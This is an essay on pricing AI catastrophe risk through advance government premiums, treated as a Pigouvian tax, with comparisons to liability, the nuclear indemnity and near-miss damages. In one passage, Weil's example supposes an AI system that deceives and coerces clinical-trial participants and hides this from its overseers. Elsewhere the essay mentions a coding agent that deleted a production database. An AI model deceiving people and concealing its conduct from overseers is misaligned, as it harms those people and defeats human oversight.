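# Risk-priced premiums as a Pigouvian tax on AI catastrophe risk

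## What problem is a catastrophe premium meant to solve?

A catastrophe premium is a fee that frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would owe the government before any disaster happened. The fee would rise with the danger a developer's systems pose, and in exchange the government would promise to pay the developer's liabilities if a disaster came. This looks like insurance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a mandatory scheme of this kind and notes that it could also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity imposes on others. The tax view explains more of the scheme, because the government's promise to pay is worth nothing in the very worst outcomes.

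### Taxes and lawsuits

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who have no part in the activity that causes it. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, gives the example of a factory whose smoke does $1,000 of damage that a $100 scrubber would prevent. Unless the law intervenes or the neighbours jointly pay for the scrubber, the owner has no reason to install one, because the damage falls on other people.

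In the 1920s the British economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing a harmful activity by the amount of damage it does. Suppose a factory's smoke does $1,000 of damage and a scrubber that would stop it costs $100. An owner taxed $1,000 for the smoke will buy the scrubber. The tax office needs to know how much damage the smoke does, but not what a scrubber costs or even that scrubbers exist. If the scrubber cost $3,000 instead, the owner would pay the tax and keep making smoke. By Pigou's reasoning that would be the right result, because stopping the smoke would cost more than the damage it does.

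Many activities create only a chance of harm, so a Pigouvian tax on them has to be a tax on the risk. The tax equals the expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A factory that runs a 1% risk of a $1 million spill owes $10,000, whether or not the spill happens.

Courts can create the same incentive by making firms pay for harm after it happens. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for it, careless or not. A firm that faces a 1% chance of a $1 million judgment has the same average cost as under the tax, and it will buy any precaution that reduces the expected judgment by more than the precaution costs. The tax is due ex ante, before any harm occurs, and is based on an estimate, while damages are due ex post, only after the harm can be measured.

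Holding developers liable after harm occurs has advantages over taxing the risk in advance. A court needs to establish only the harm that occurred, while a tax office must estimate the likelihood and size of harm that has not. The legal system also spends money on a case only when someone sues. Shavell observes that societies rely mainly on liability and regulation to control risky activities and make comparatively little use of corrective taxes. Anyone who wants to charge AI developers in advance therefore has to show that lawsuits would not control the risk adequately.

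### When the harm is larger than the firm

Liability rules fail when the defendant cannot pay. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and Shavell (1986) analyzed the incentives of such defendants in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with $30,000 of assets who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat that accident like one that costs $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. In another of Shavell's examples, an electric utility worth $100 million considers building a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. Since the owners stand to lose only the $100 million, they may build a plant that is not worth its risks and then spend too little on making it safe.

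Such a firm also won't buy insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses that the victims would otherwise have borne.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that this problem affects large firms as well as small ones, although for a company with considerable assets it matters only where the potential catastrophe is very big. The evidence comes from studies of environmental liability, which Trout reviews and which found strong signs that firms behave as the theory predicts. An opposing effect is that part of the money a nearly insolvent firm spends on safety would otherwise have gone to its victims after an accident, which lowers the firm's own cost of safety. This discount shrinks as accidents become less likely, and for a rare catastrophe it is close to nothing.

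A lawsuit can also fail for reasons other than bankruptcy. Suing takes years and requires working courts, surviving records and some way of tracing the harm to its cause. A disaster that brought down power grids or the banking system could damage all of these. After human extinction, no one would be left to sue, hear the case or receive compensation.

How badly liability fails therefore depends on the scale of the harm, and so does the remedy. The smallest harms are insurable accidents, such as the airline chatbot that invented a refund policy and the coding agent that deleted a production database. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) list both in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report with contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies. They judge that private insurers could also absorb AI catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. Insurers also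 consider factors other than size. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) condenses the classical tests of insurability into six, including that the loss should be random, that its probability and severity should be possible to assess, and that the maximum loss should be limited.

Trout and colleagues use the term "societal-scale risks" for risks too large for private insurance, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with an engineered pathogen, with direct losses of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. For comparison, they put the direct health-related losses of the COVID-19 pandemic at over $10 trillion in the United States alone. No company has assets on that scale. (A few of the richest technology companies could probably pay a $50 billion judgment that no insurer would cover, so a loss can be too large to insure privately without bankrupting the firm.)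 A government can still pay something after a societal-scale disaster, because it can tax survivors and borrow from them.

Extinction is different in kind. Here, as Trout concedes in a footnote to the indemnity proposal, governments are judgment-proof as well.

### What a premium pays for

An ordinary insurance premium starts from expected loss. If a policyholder has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, the insurer must collect at least $500,000 a year to cover its average payout. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles* (2021) also names the expenses of settling claims and running the business, and the cost of capital, which is the return investors require on the money an insurer keeps in reserve for bad years. The amount by which a premium exceeds expected loss is called the loading.

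For AI the loading could be substantial. Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula that multiplies severity, probability and exposure (how much the customer uses the system), adjusts the result for the system's design and sector, adds a loading for accumulation risk, and divides the total by one minus the insurer's profit margin. With a margin of 20%, the $500,000 above becomes $625,000 before any loading for accumulation. Accumulation risk is the danger that one cause produces claims from many customers at once. A single defect could do this because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

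Under a government indemnity, the state replaces the insurer and promises to pay the covered party's liabilities. It can promise more than an insurer because it does not have to set the capital aside beforehand. The usual precedent is American nuclear power. Trout and colleagues describe how, under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurance covers roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the reactor industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest.

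A promise like this can encourage recklessness if the government gives it away. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States set up a federal backstop for terrorism insurance. Trout and colleagues describe it as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard, in which people take less care because somebody else bears the loss. Charging nothing and promising nothing is hardly an option either, because no government can credibly swear in advance that it will let a vital industry fail or leave disaster victims without relief. Developers of dangerous systems therefore already have a kind of guarantee without paying for it.

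### Care and activity

How a charge affects behaviour depends on what makes it rise or fall. Economists distinguish between the care people take when doing something and their activity level, which is how much of it they do. For a motorist, care is how cautiously they drive each mile, and the activity level is how many miles they drive. For an AI developer, care would include testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft and holding back a release that looks unsafe. The activity level would be how many large models the company trains and how widely it sells them.

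The distinction between how carefully firms act and how much risky activity they undertake matters because a policy can correct one without correcting the other. In most accident cases, courts apply a negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only for harm caused by insufficient care. Shavell shows that this rule can lead firms to take proper care but still do too much of the risky activity, since a careful firm never pays for the accidents that happen anyway. Strict liability and Pigouvian taxes correct both problems, at least in theory.

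A flat premium, one that ignores the payer's precautions, has the opposite defect. It makes the activity more expensive but gives the payer no reason to be careful. The indemnity fees for American nuclear plants were close to flat. The government calculated them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by fixed factors, and Trout points out that an operator could therefore lower the fee only by designing a smaller plant. A risk-priced premium falls when the developer becomes safer, so it also gives the developer a reason to be careful.

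But this holds only if whoever sets the price can observe the firm's precautions. In Shavell's model, if the law compels firms to buy full cover and insurers cannot observe what they do, firms take no care at all. That is worse than having no insurance, because uninsured firms at least have their own assets to lose. The utility with the nuclear plant would neglect operator training if nobody could check it. Private insurers do some checking. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on the findings of engineering safety reports. It is much less certain that anyone could inspect a frontier developer's precautions as well as an engineer can inspect a reactor.

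Beyond some point, more financial pressure may also stop making developers more careful. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), a companion paper on the nuclear precedent, suggests that raising the cap on a developer's liability far above about $200 billion would probably just reduce activity, because spending to prevent very rare disasters responds little to larger stakes. Trout offers no data for this, and the effect could be different in a field where safety research is still young.

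### Deterring without paying

A premium can deter a harm even when nobody could ever pay for the damage. Suppose the firm with a 1% risk of a $1 million spill has only $100,000. A court could collect only a tenth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit is a tenth as strong as it should be. But the firm can pay the expected harm of $10,000, as Shavell points out in recommending corrective taxes for judgment-proof firms. It pays this premium whether or not the spill occurs. If better equipment would halve the risk, the premium would drop to $5,000, so the firm has a reason to spend up to $5,000 on the equipment. This incentive doesn't depend on anyone compensating the victims, so it would also work for a harm that no government could make good, provided that somebody can put a probability and a money value on the harm and the developer can afford the resulting premium. Compensation is a separate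 benefit, valuable after a disaster that people and institutions survive, but impossible after extinction.

The premium's effect then depends on how accurately the risk is estimated. A court awarding damages after a spill can examine the harm, but an official pricing the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe has no observed harm to check the estimate against. If the estimate is a tenth of the true risk, the premium will be as weak a deterrent as the lawsuit it was supposed to replace.

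Other instruments could address the same gap. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed near-miss damages, which courts would award as punitive damages against a developer whose system causes a small harm that could easily have been enormous. A direct risk tax would charge developers for estimated danger, as the premium does, but would not provide insurance cover. A licensing fee usually recovers what a regulator spends on supervising the industry, so its size may bear no relation to expected harm. An approval requirement forbids a developer to train or release a system until a regulator accepts that the system is safe enough, but it sets no price on the risk.

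## How can a premium deter a harm that could never be compensated?

Economists compare lawsuits, taxes and insurance with a very small model of accidents. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives a clear version. A firm spends an amount x on care. Care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), though each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm H. Society bears the cost of the care and of the accidents, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

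x + p(x)H.

At that level, the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. In symbols, 1 = −p′(x)H, where p′(x) is how much one more dollar of care changes the probability of harm (a negative number). A firm that spends less passes up precautions that cost less than the expected harm they would prevent.

A firm under strict liability pays for its care, x, and for any accident, but it cannot pay more than its assets, A. If A is smaller than the harm, H, the firm minimises x + p(x)A, where p(x) is the probability of an accident, and stops spending on care when 1 = −p′(x)A. Even a far-sighted, well-informed firm stops too early, because each reduction in that probability saves it only A/H of what it saves society.

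Now suppose the firm must pay p(x)H in advance and owes nothing afterwards. It minimises x + p(x)H, the same total cost that society faces, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. Its assets no longer affect this choice, as long as they cover the premium.

The same sum determines whether the firm should operate at all. A project is worth doing if its gain exceeds x + p(x)H at the best level of care. A liable firm compares the gain with the smaller sum x + p(x)A, so it may go ahead with projects that do more expected harm than good.

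### A $10 trillion catastrophe

Suppose a developer has $50 billion of assets and plans a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The developer could cut that chance to 0.05% by spending $1 billion on safety work. Expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, a reduction worth five times the cost of the work. These numbers are invented.

Liability gives the developer almost no reason to do the safety work. The developer can lose at most $50 billion, so the work would cost $1 billion and reduce its expected loss by only $25 million, from $50 million to $25 million. The work would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $2 trillion to lose, and only the most valuable companies in the world are worth that much. Larger damages awards wouldn't help, because the developer already can't pay the smaller ones.

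In Shavell's 1986 model, a negligence rule gives a stronger incentive than strict liability, because a firm that takes the required care escapes liability completely, while under strict liability care only makes it less likely to owe money. If courts required the $1 billion of safety work, doing it would save the developer the whole $50 million, which is still only a twentieth of what the work costs.

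With a risk-priced premium and no loading, the developer owes $10 billion without the safety work and $5 billion with it. The work costs $1 billion, so doing it leaves the developer $4 billion better off. If each further billion halved the risk again, the second would save $2.5 billion, the third $1.25 billion, and the fourth only $625 million. The developer would therefore stop after three, with a risk of 0.0125% and a premium of $1.25 billion. The premium does not push the risk to zero, because further precautions would cost more than the expected harm they prevent.

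The official who sets the premium can make quite large errors without changing this result. The developer will do the first $1 billion of work as long as its premium falls by more than $1 billion. If the official valued the catastrophe at $3 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the premium would fall by $1.5 billion and the developer would still do the work. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the premium would fall by only $500 million and the developer would not do the work.

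A premium is also limited by what the developer can pay. If the risk were above 0.5%, the expected harm would exceed $50 billion, and the developer couldn't pay the full premium either.

### The price has to respond to care

The argument so far depends on the premium falling when the developer does the safety work. Suppose the government charges a flat $10 billion instead. The developer pays the same amount whether or not it does the work, so its only financial reason for care is the threat of being sued. After paying the premium, it also has less to lose in a lawsuit, $40 billion instead of $50 billion, so the safety work saves it $20 million in expected liability. Shavell illustrates this effect with a person who has $100,000, pays $10,000 for insurance, and then has at most $90,000 at stake.

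If the government also promises to pay all the developer's liabilities, the safety work saves the developer nothing. The developer is then like the nuclear utility Shavell describes, which is fully covered by an insurer that cannot check how the utility trains its operators.

A flat premium still affects whether the developer goes ahead. The table shows what happens to two projects, worth $8 billion and $12 billion to the developer before any spending on safety and nothing to anyone else. It assumes that the only safety work available is the first $1 billion.

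| Arrangement | $8 billion project | $12 billion project |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Goes ahead without safety work; society loses $2 billion | Goes ahead without safety work; society gains $2 billion |
| Flat $10 billion premium | Does not go ahead | Goes ahead without safety work; society gains $2 billion |
| Risk-priced premium | Goes ahead with safety work; society gains $2 billion | Goes ahead with safety work; society gains $6 billion |

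The flat premium prevents the smaller project, which is better than letting it run without safety work. But the project would have been worth doing with safety work, and the flat premium doesn't fall if the developer does that work. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) proves more generally that if a tax cannot depend on precautions, firms take none, and the amount of activity is right only given the unnecessarily dangerous technology they use.

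A tax might ignore precautions because they are expensive to verify, or because firms choose them after the tax is due. The timing problem could be serious for AI, because a developer that pays before it trains a model still has to guard the model against theft and decide how to release it. The fee it has already paid gives it no reason to do either well. The government would have to offer refunds or charge again at later stages to give it one.

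Private insurers that cannot observe a customer's care can also leave part of the loss with the customer. Trout lists such deductibles among the standard tools against moral hazard. They work for ordinary accidents, but for a $10 trillion catastrophe even a deductible equal to everything the developer owns would restore only the original $25 million incentive. Shavell finds that a minimum asset requirement can be better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe care, because it keeps the owners' money at risk, but in this example the minimum would have to be $2 trillion.

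### Should the premium replace liability?

Shavell's comparison of taxes with lawsuits does not favour taxes overall, because a tax office has much more to measure than a court. For every oil tanker, it would have to consider the hull's strength, the crew's training and how much a spill would damage fishing and tourism. Shavell conjectures that taxes work better than liability for general air and water pollution, where a given quantity does about the same harm whoever discharges it and victims can seldom prove the source. In a longer treatment, *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2011) suggests that this helps explain why corrective taxes are rare outside pollution.

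The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on precautions that vary between firms and are hard to observe, as with tankers, and lawsuits do little to deter it, as with smog. In Shavell's model, the tax works better than liability if injurers are unlikely enough to be sued. The developer in the example would lose at most 0.5% of the harm it caused, which gives it the same incentives as a 1-in-200 chance of paying in full. Neither liability nor a flat premium would lead it to do the safety work, but the flat premium would at least stop the $8 billion project.

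When both liability and a tax are available, Shavell recommends making firms fully liable and setting the tax to cover only the expected harm that liability misses. The model covers firms that escape lawsuits, not firms that run out of money, but similar arithmetic works for both. A developer that remained liable up to its assets, A, would owe a premium of p(x)(H − A). Its expected liability would be p(x)A, so the premium and the liability would add up to p(x)H, the full expected harm.

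This lowers the premium for the $10 trillion catastrophe only slightly, from $10 billion to $9.95 billion. For a $60 billion disaster with the same 0.1% probability, it lowers the premium from $60 million to $10 million. If the government charged the full $60 million and left the developer liable too, the developer would pay almost twice for the same harm.

An indemnity also prevents double payment, because it removes the developer's liability. Which method the government uses matters little if the premium accurately reflects how careful a developer is. If the premium reflects this badly, a developer that is still liable has some reason to be careful, which a full indemnity would remove. Shavell's preference for using liability as fully as possible therefore weighs against a full indemnity unless the government is confident in its pricing.

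### Finding someone else to pay

Defenders of Pigou's approach say the state can instead require a risky firm to find a guarantor, such as a bank, an insurer or a parent company, that will pay if the firm can't. American law already requires some form of financial assurance from landfills, mines and ships carrying oil. *From Pigou to Extended Liability* (Tirole, 2009) examines when requiring a guarantor works.

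Tirole assumes that the state can already collect money from firms while they are healthy, so it does not need a guarantor merely to provide funds. A guarantor helps only if it knows more about the firm than the state does. The state can then charge the guarantor for the harm and leave it to supervise the firm. This is a good argument for private insurance of moderate risks, but it does not apply to a government indemnity, because the state is then the guarantor and gains no information by taking on that role. Inspectors, outside experts or the developers would have to supply the information needed to set the premium.

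Developers could also guarantee one another's liabilities, as the owners of American reactors do. But firms that pay for a failed partner may get into trouble themselves, which Tirole calls a snowball effect. In Tirole's model, the state should make surviving firms contribute only if they tend to be in reasonably good financial health when others fail. If one firm's failure suggests that the survivors are struggling too, the state should support them instead.

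An AI catastrophe would probably hurt the whole industry, since customers and investors would have reason to abandon every developer with similar models. A levy on the surviving developers might then raise little money, and collecting it might bankrupt more of them. A premium avoids this problem because developers pay it while they are still solvent.

Another of Tirole's results is less favourable to a full premium. The weaker a firm's finances and governance, the further its charge should fall below the harm it causes, because a full charge could prevent it from raising money at all. By this reasoning, a poorly funded AI company should get a discount. But Tirole's model assumes that the state wants the firms to exist, and its examples of harm are lost jobs, polluted sites and failed banks. Tirole also observes that leniency favours financially weak firms over stronger ones, even though the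 weak firms are more likely to cause the damage. That would be a bad policy for companies that could cause a $10 trillion loss.

### Is it insurance at all?

Unlike most insurance buyers, the developer in the example would pay far more than its protection is worth. An indemnity against the $10 trillion catastrophe protects it from a 0.1% chance of losing $50 billion, which is worth $50 million to a firm that cares only about its average return. The premium is $10 billion, so only 0.5% of the payment buys the developer anything. The other 99.5% is a tax, so no developer would buy this cover voluntarily.

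The share of the premium that works as insurance depends on the size of the disaster. When the harm (H) exceeds the developer's assets (A), that share is A/H. For a developer with $50 billion in assets, it would be half in a $100 billion disaster. In a $40 billion disaster, which the developer could pay for itself, the whole premium would be insurance.

An insurer would also calculate the price differently, because it charges for what it expects to pay out. Suppose the government promised to pay at most $1 trillion after a catastrophe. An ordinary premium for that promise would be $1 billion. The safety work would lower it to $500 million, which is too small a saving for the developer to do the work. There would be no payout after human extinction, so the ordinary premium for extinction is zero. To deter extinction, the government has to base the charge on the harm rather than the payout.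 That charge is a tax, even if the developer receives an indemnity certificate in return.

Trout concedes that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks. This removes only one of Trout's several reasons for a government to run an indemnity programme, the financial one that money collected in advance reduces what the treasury loses later. The reason that matters for deterrence, that a risk-priced fee makes carelessness expensive, still holds.

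For disasters that institutions survive, the indemnity also has uses beyond compensating victims. Trout expects it to make the law more predictable and to replace large, uncertain costs after an accident with known, manageable costs before it. That predictability may make developers more willing to accept the programme, which is a political advantage but does not make them more careful.

A government can tax developers for risk and compensate victims without using one contract for both. Shavell mentions public funds that compensate victims when injurers cannot pay, and cites New Jersey's fund for people injured in car accidents, to which motor insurers contribute. An AI fund could work similarly. Developers would remain liable up to the value of their assets and pay a premium for the risk of harm beyond that. The fund would pay victims whatever the developers could not.

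This arrangement would also limit the damage from bad pricing, which is greatest for smaller disasters. The developer in the example could pay for a $40 billion disaster in full, so the threat of a lawsuit already gives it the right incentive. A full indemnity at a flat price would remove that incentive. For the $10 trillion catastrophe, the same indemnity would remove only a $25 million incentive, which was too small to change anything. A government that doubts its ability to price care should therefore indemnify only losses above what the developer can pay.

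## How would the proposed government programme charge developers?

Trout calls the proposed scheme the AI Disaster Insurance Program. The proposal dates from 2024, was revised in July 2025, and is a few pages long. Trout explains how the government would calculate the fee, but gives no figures for the fee itself, the model size at which it would start, or the maximum government payout.

### From a training run to a fee

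Membership would be compulsory for any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of effective compute. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. A government agency would estimate this factor. If better algorithms let a developer get the same model from half as many operations, the factor doubles, so the model stays above the threshold.

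Developers would pay a fee for each training run, and Trout recommends basing it on the run's effective compute. To set the scale of the fee, an agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a survey would be used to estimate its probability. Most respondents would be independent experts, but the developers would answer too. In one sample question, respondents estimate how likely a given disaster is, within a given period, for an AI trained on a given amount of compute.

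Trout does not write out a formula, but these parts imply that the fee is each catastrophe's probability multiplied by its estimated harm, added up across all the catastrophes. As an invented example, suppose the agency values the harm from an engineered pandemic at $10 trillion and from a long collapse of the power grid at $500 billion. For a model of a certain size, the survey results give probabilities of 0.01% and 0.1%. The expected harms are then $1 billion and $500 million, so the developer would pay $1.5 billion in fees for a training run of that size. Repeating the calculation for other sizes gives the full fee scale.

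The government would pay respondents under a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that prove more common than the respondents predicted. Because a developer gains by understating the risk, the government could leave out that developer's answer when calculating the developer's fee.

The survey would take place at regular intervals, perhaps once a year, and the fee scale would stay fixed between surveys, so developers would know the fee for a training run before starting it. A developer that skipped a survey could not train a frontier model until the next one, and those that answered several in a row might get a small discount. Developers would also learn from the questions which dangers raise their fees. Trout considers this a clearer signal than the near-miss damages that Weil proposes.

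Trout expects a survey to be cheaper than inspections, in which the government would be trying to catch up with companies that know far more than it does. A survey would also let developers reveal how dangerous they think their work is without handing over sensitive details. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

### Why the government would deal with developers directly

The government could instead sell reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, as it does for terrorism risk. Trout prefers an indemnity because it lets the government charge the companies creating the risk directly. If the government charged an insurer extra for covering a careless developer, the insurer might spread the extra cost over all its customers, and the careless developer would hardly notice. Under an indemnity, the developer would pay the full extra charge itself.

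Removing the insurers has a drawback, because some of them are good at inspection and the 2024 programme has nothing comparable. Trout notes in the later article on regulation by insurance that American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US reactors, keeps nuclear engineers on its permanent staff and inspects plants regularly.

The charge also has to fall on whoever can reduce the risk. In the companion paper on nuclear power, Trout argues that developers should be strictly and exclusively liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Under exclusive liability, victims could sue only the developer, not the business using the model. Lawyers call this channelling liability, and American nuclear law provides the precedent.

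Trout's main reason for channelling liability to developers is that they can usually prevent such harm at the lowest cost. A business using a model can do less to prevent accidents when the model acts with less supervision, or when the developer knows more about it than the business does. Channelling also makes the pricing manageable, because the government would bill only a few developers. If thousands of businesses shared the liability for a disaster, it would have to estimate and bill each one's share of the risk.

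The drawback is that users would not pay for harm caused by their own carelessness. A power company that carelessly gave an AI agent access to its grid would owe nothing to the victims of any resulting catastrophe, and its carelessness would eventually raise developers' fees. Developers could forbid such uses in their contracts, but they would have to find out about them first.

### The nuclear fee

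The indemnity fee for American reactors shows what happens when a government prices by size alone. Under the NRC's *§ 140.7 Fees*, a regulation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a reactor with between $400 million and $500 million of government indemnity owes $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity. The rate falls in steps as the indemnity gets smaller, down to $6 for anything under $100 million. At the full rate,

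annual fee = $30 × thermal capacity in thousands of kilowatts.

In Hanson's *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2021), the commission's chairman approved a draft report to Congress that gives the same rates and dates the schedule to 1977. The draft also contains estimates of the costliest accident at several reactors, which can be used to check how well the formula follows risk. For Unit 2 at Indian Point, near New York City, the estimated cost was $42.2 billion and the annual probability was 0.000065%, so the expected harm was about $27,000 a year. For Unit 2 at Nine Mile Point, in a rural part of the same state, the estimated cost was only $10.9 billion, but the accident was ten times as likely, so the expected harm was about $74,000 a year.

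The Indian Point reactor had a thermal capacity of 3,216 megawatts and the Nine Mile Point reactor 3,467. At $30 per thousand kilowatts, their fees would be $96,480 and $104,010. Nine Mile Point's fee would be only 8% higher, although its estimated risk was 2.7 times as large, so power is a poor guide to the danger. The risk estimates cover only one kind of accident at each plant, so they can't show whether the fees were too high or too low overall. Extra training or maintenance would not have reduced either fee.

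Reactors this large no longer qualify for the indemnity. Congress created it in 1957 to provide up to $500 million on top of private insurance, and *Public Law 94-197* (1975) began to phase it out. Large reactors now rely on private insurance and the industry's pooled cover, which together provide about $16.3 billion per accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). If damages exceed that amount, the law commits Congress only to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary.

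Trout wants a similar exit for AI, with the programme either expiring on a set date or passing more of the risk to developers as they become able to bear it. In the 1975 debate, quoted in the draft approved by Hanson, Senator Tunney similarly described the nuclear indemnity as a way to give a young industry time to build a safety record and grow rich enough to carry its own risks. That works for losses an industry can eventually cover, but no plausible growth would let AI developers pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the programme expired, that risk would again have no price.

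### Would one developer's safeguards lower its fee?

Between surveys, a fee based only on compute has the same flaw as the nuclear fee, because developers that train models of the same size pay the same amount, however careful they are. But the AI fee can change after each annual survey, whereas the nuclear schedule has not changed since 1977. These changes reward care only to the extent that they result from a developer's own efforts.

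In the earlier example, $1 billion of safety work halves a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and so lowers the developer's own premium from $10 billion to $5 billion. Now suppose ten developers each train one model of the same size, and the experts answer the survey by estimating the average risk. If one developer does the safety work, the average falls only from 0.1% to 0.095%, and every developer's fee drops to $9.5 billion. That developer has spent $1 billion to save $500 million, while each of its nine rivals has saved $500 million without spending anything.

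That developer will not do the work, although it would reduce expected harm by $5 billion. The developer would get even the $500 million only after the next survey, and only if it trains another model.

If the $1 billion instead pays for research that all ten developers adopt, the average risk halves and each fee falls by $5 billion, so a single developer could pay for the research alone and still save $4 billion overall. A fee set by a compute scale therefore rewards safety improvements across the industry much more than safeguards that protect only one company's models. Each developer would still prefer a rival to pay for the research, and Trout's plan to spend some of the fees on it partly addresses this problem.

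The government could improve the incentive by asking the experts about each developer separately. Trout mentions an "individualized" fee, but only when discussing whose answers to leave out, and the sample question refers only to compute. With separate questions, a careful developer could keep the full saving if the respondents knew about its safeguards. The developer's own staff know the most about those safeguards, but the government would ignore their answer. Competitors know less and would benefit from exaggerating the developer's risk. The government would probably need inspections to inform the independent experts, although the survey was supposed to make inspections unnecessary.

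A simpler method would be to require particular precautions. Insurers often do this when they can't tell how risky a customer is. Cyber insurers, for instance, may refuse to cover a company that lets employees log in with only a password. A government could likewise withhold the indemnity, or charge more for it, until a developer had adopted certain precautions. This would reward developers only for the precautions on the government's list.

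The survey has a similar gap, because a disaster that nobody asks about adds nothing to the fee. Trout reviewed how insurers have priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and found that they coped fairly well with dangers they had recognised but failed ruinously with those they had not thought of.

### Trout's later position

By December 2025, Trout was more cautious about government pricing. New methods such as prediction markets might help a government set risk-based premiums, but "considerable work remains to make these viable". Trout also accepts that a government agency would find the risk as hard to price as insurers do, because nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the AI industry.

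Trout now argues more modestly that crude premiums, based on a company's size or the sector it serves, can at least restrain its activity level, even if they do little to make it more careful. Cyber insurance is some evidence that insurers can get total premiums right. In 2017, the year of the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, cyber insurers' losses came to only 32.4% of their premiums, a smaller share than in earlier years. Trout points out that this is little evidence of whether any particular customer's premium matched its risk. A compute scale could likewise be right on average but charge almost every developer the wrong price.

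Trout is more critical of the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, a US compensation fund financed mostly by a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. In theory, such funds produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and Trout considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A fee per unit of compute would differ from a tax per barrel only to the extent that the survey adjusted the fee for risk.

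Trout has also changed the main recommendation and now favours requiring a few frontier developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of private insurance against named catastrophes, preferably from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the article.) Government cover would still have a role above that level. Because $2 billion is only 0.02% of the $10 trillion loss in the example, the new recommendation leaves most of the pricing problem unsolved.

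### Where policy stands in late 2026

No government appears to have adopted a risk-priced indemnity for AI developers, although the evidence is better for the United States than for other countries. The closest a government has come to rejecting one was on September 15, 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged a House committee not to exempt AI companies from liability (Bracken, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). In a television interview the following week, he repeated that the government would not take over responsibility from the companies or become their "liability shield" (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026).

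The exemption Bessent refused was a free one, and neither journalist reports any discussion of a paid indemnity. The companies' requests were also narrower than Bessent's description suggests. Bracken notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a limited waiver covering certain conversations about safety, while OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

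Still, under a full indemnity the government would take over developers' liabilities, which is close to what Bessent refused, even if developers paid heavily for it. His position would be easier to reconcile with a premium that covers only the harm beyond a developer's assets and leaves the developer liable up to that point. His argument for relying on liability is also weakest in his own example, a 10% chance of human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

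The administration has instead relied on existing liability law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt whether that law is strong enough, and that few precedents settle whether developers or users should pay. The United States has therefore not channelled liability to developers, a step that Trout considers as important as the fee.

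Some members of Congress want to go further. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

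## Why charge in advance instead of after a near miss?

Courts could charge developers for catastrophe risk after a near miss instead of through an advance premium. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes this because nobody could collect adequate damages after an uninsurable catastrophe. When the kind of system that could cause such a catastrophe causes a harm its developer can afford, the developer would compensate the victims for their losses. It would also pay punitive damages on top, reflecting the expected harm from the catastrophe that did not happen.

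### The clinical trial

In Weil's main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. It struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm was $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants as punitive damages, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

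A system with more ambitious goals might have concealed its behaviour until it could do far more damage. The people who deployed this one could not have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way, so they also risked that greater damage, and Weil wants them to pay for that risk. He told the podcast AXRP, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that the expectation of large awards in such cases could make companies careful enough that they never have to pay one.

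### Weil's objection to a risk tax

Weil used to campaign for carbon taxes and still favours them. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and climate victims cannot trace their losses to a particular emitter. But two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and victims can often trace the harm to one system and its developer. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, conclude that a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. If they are right, a risk-priced premium is impractical for the same reason.

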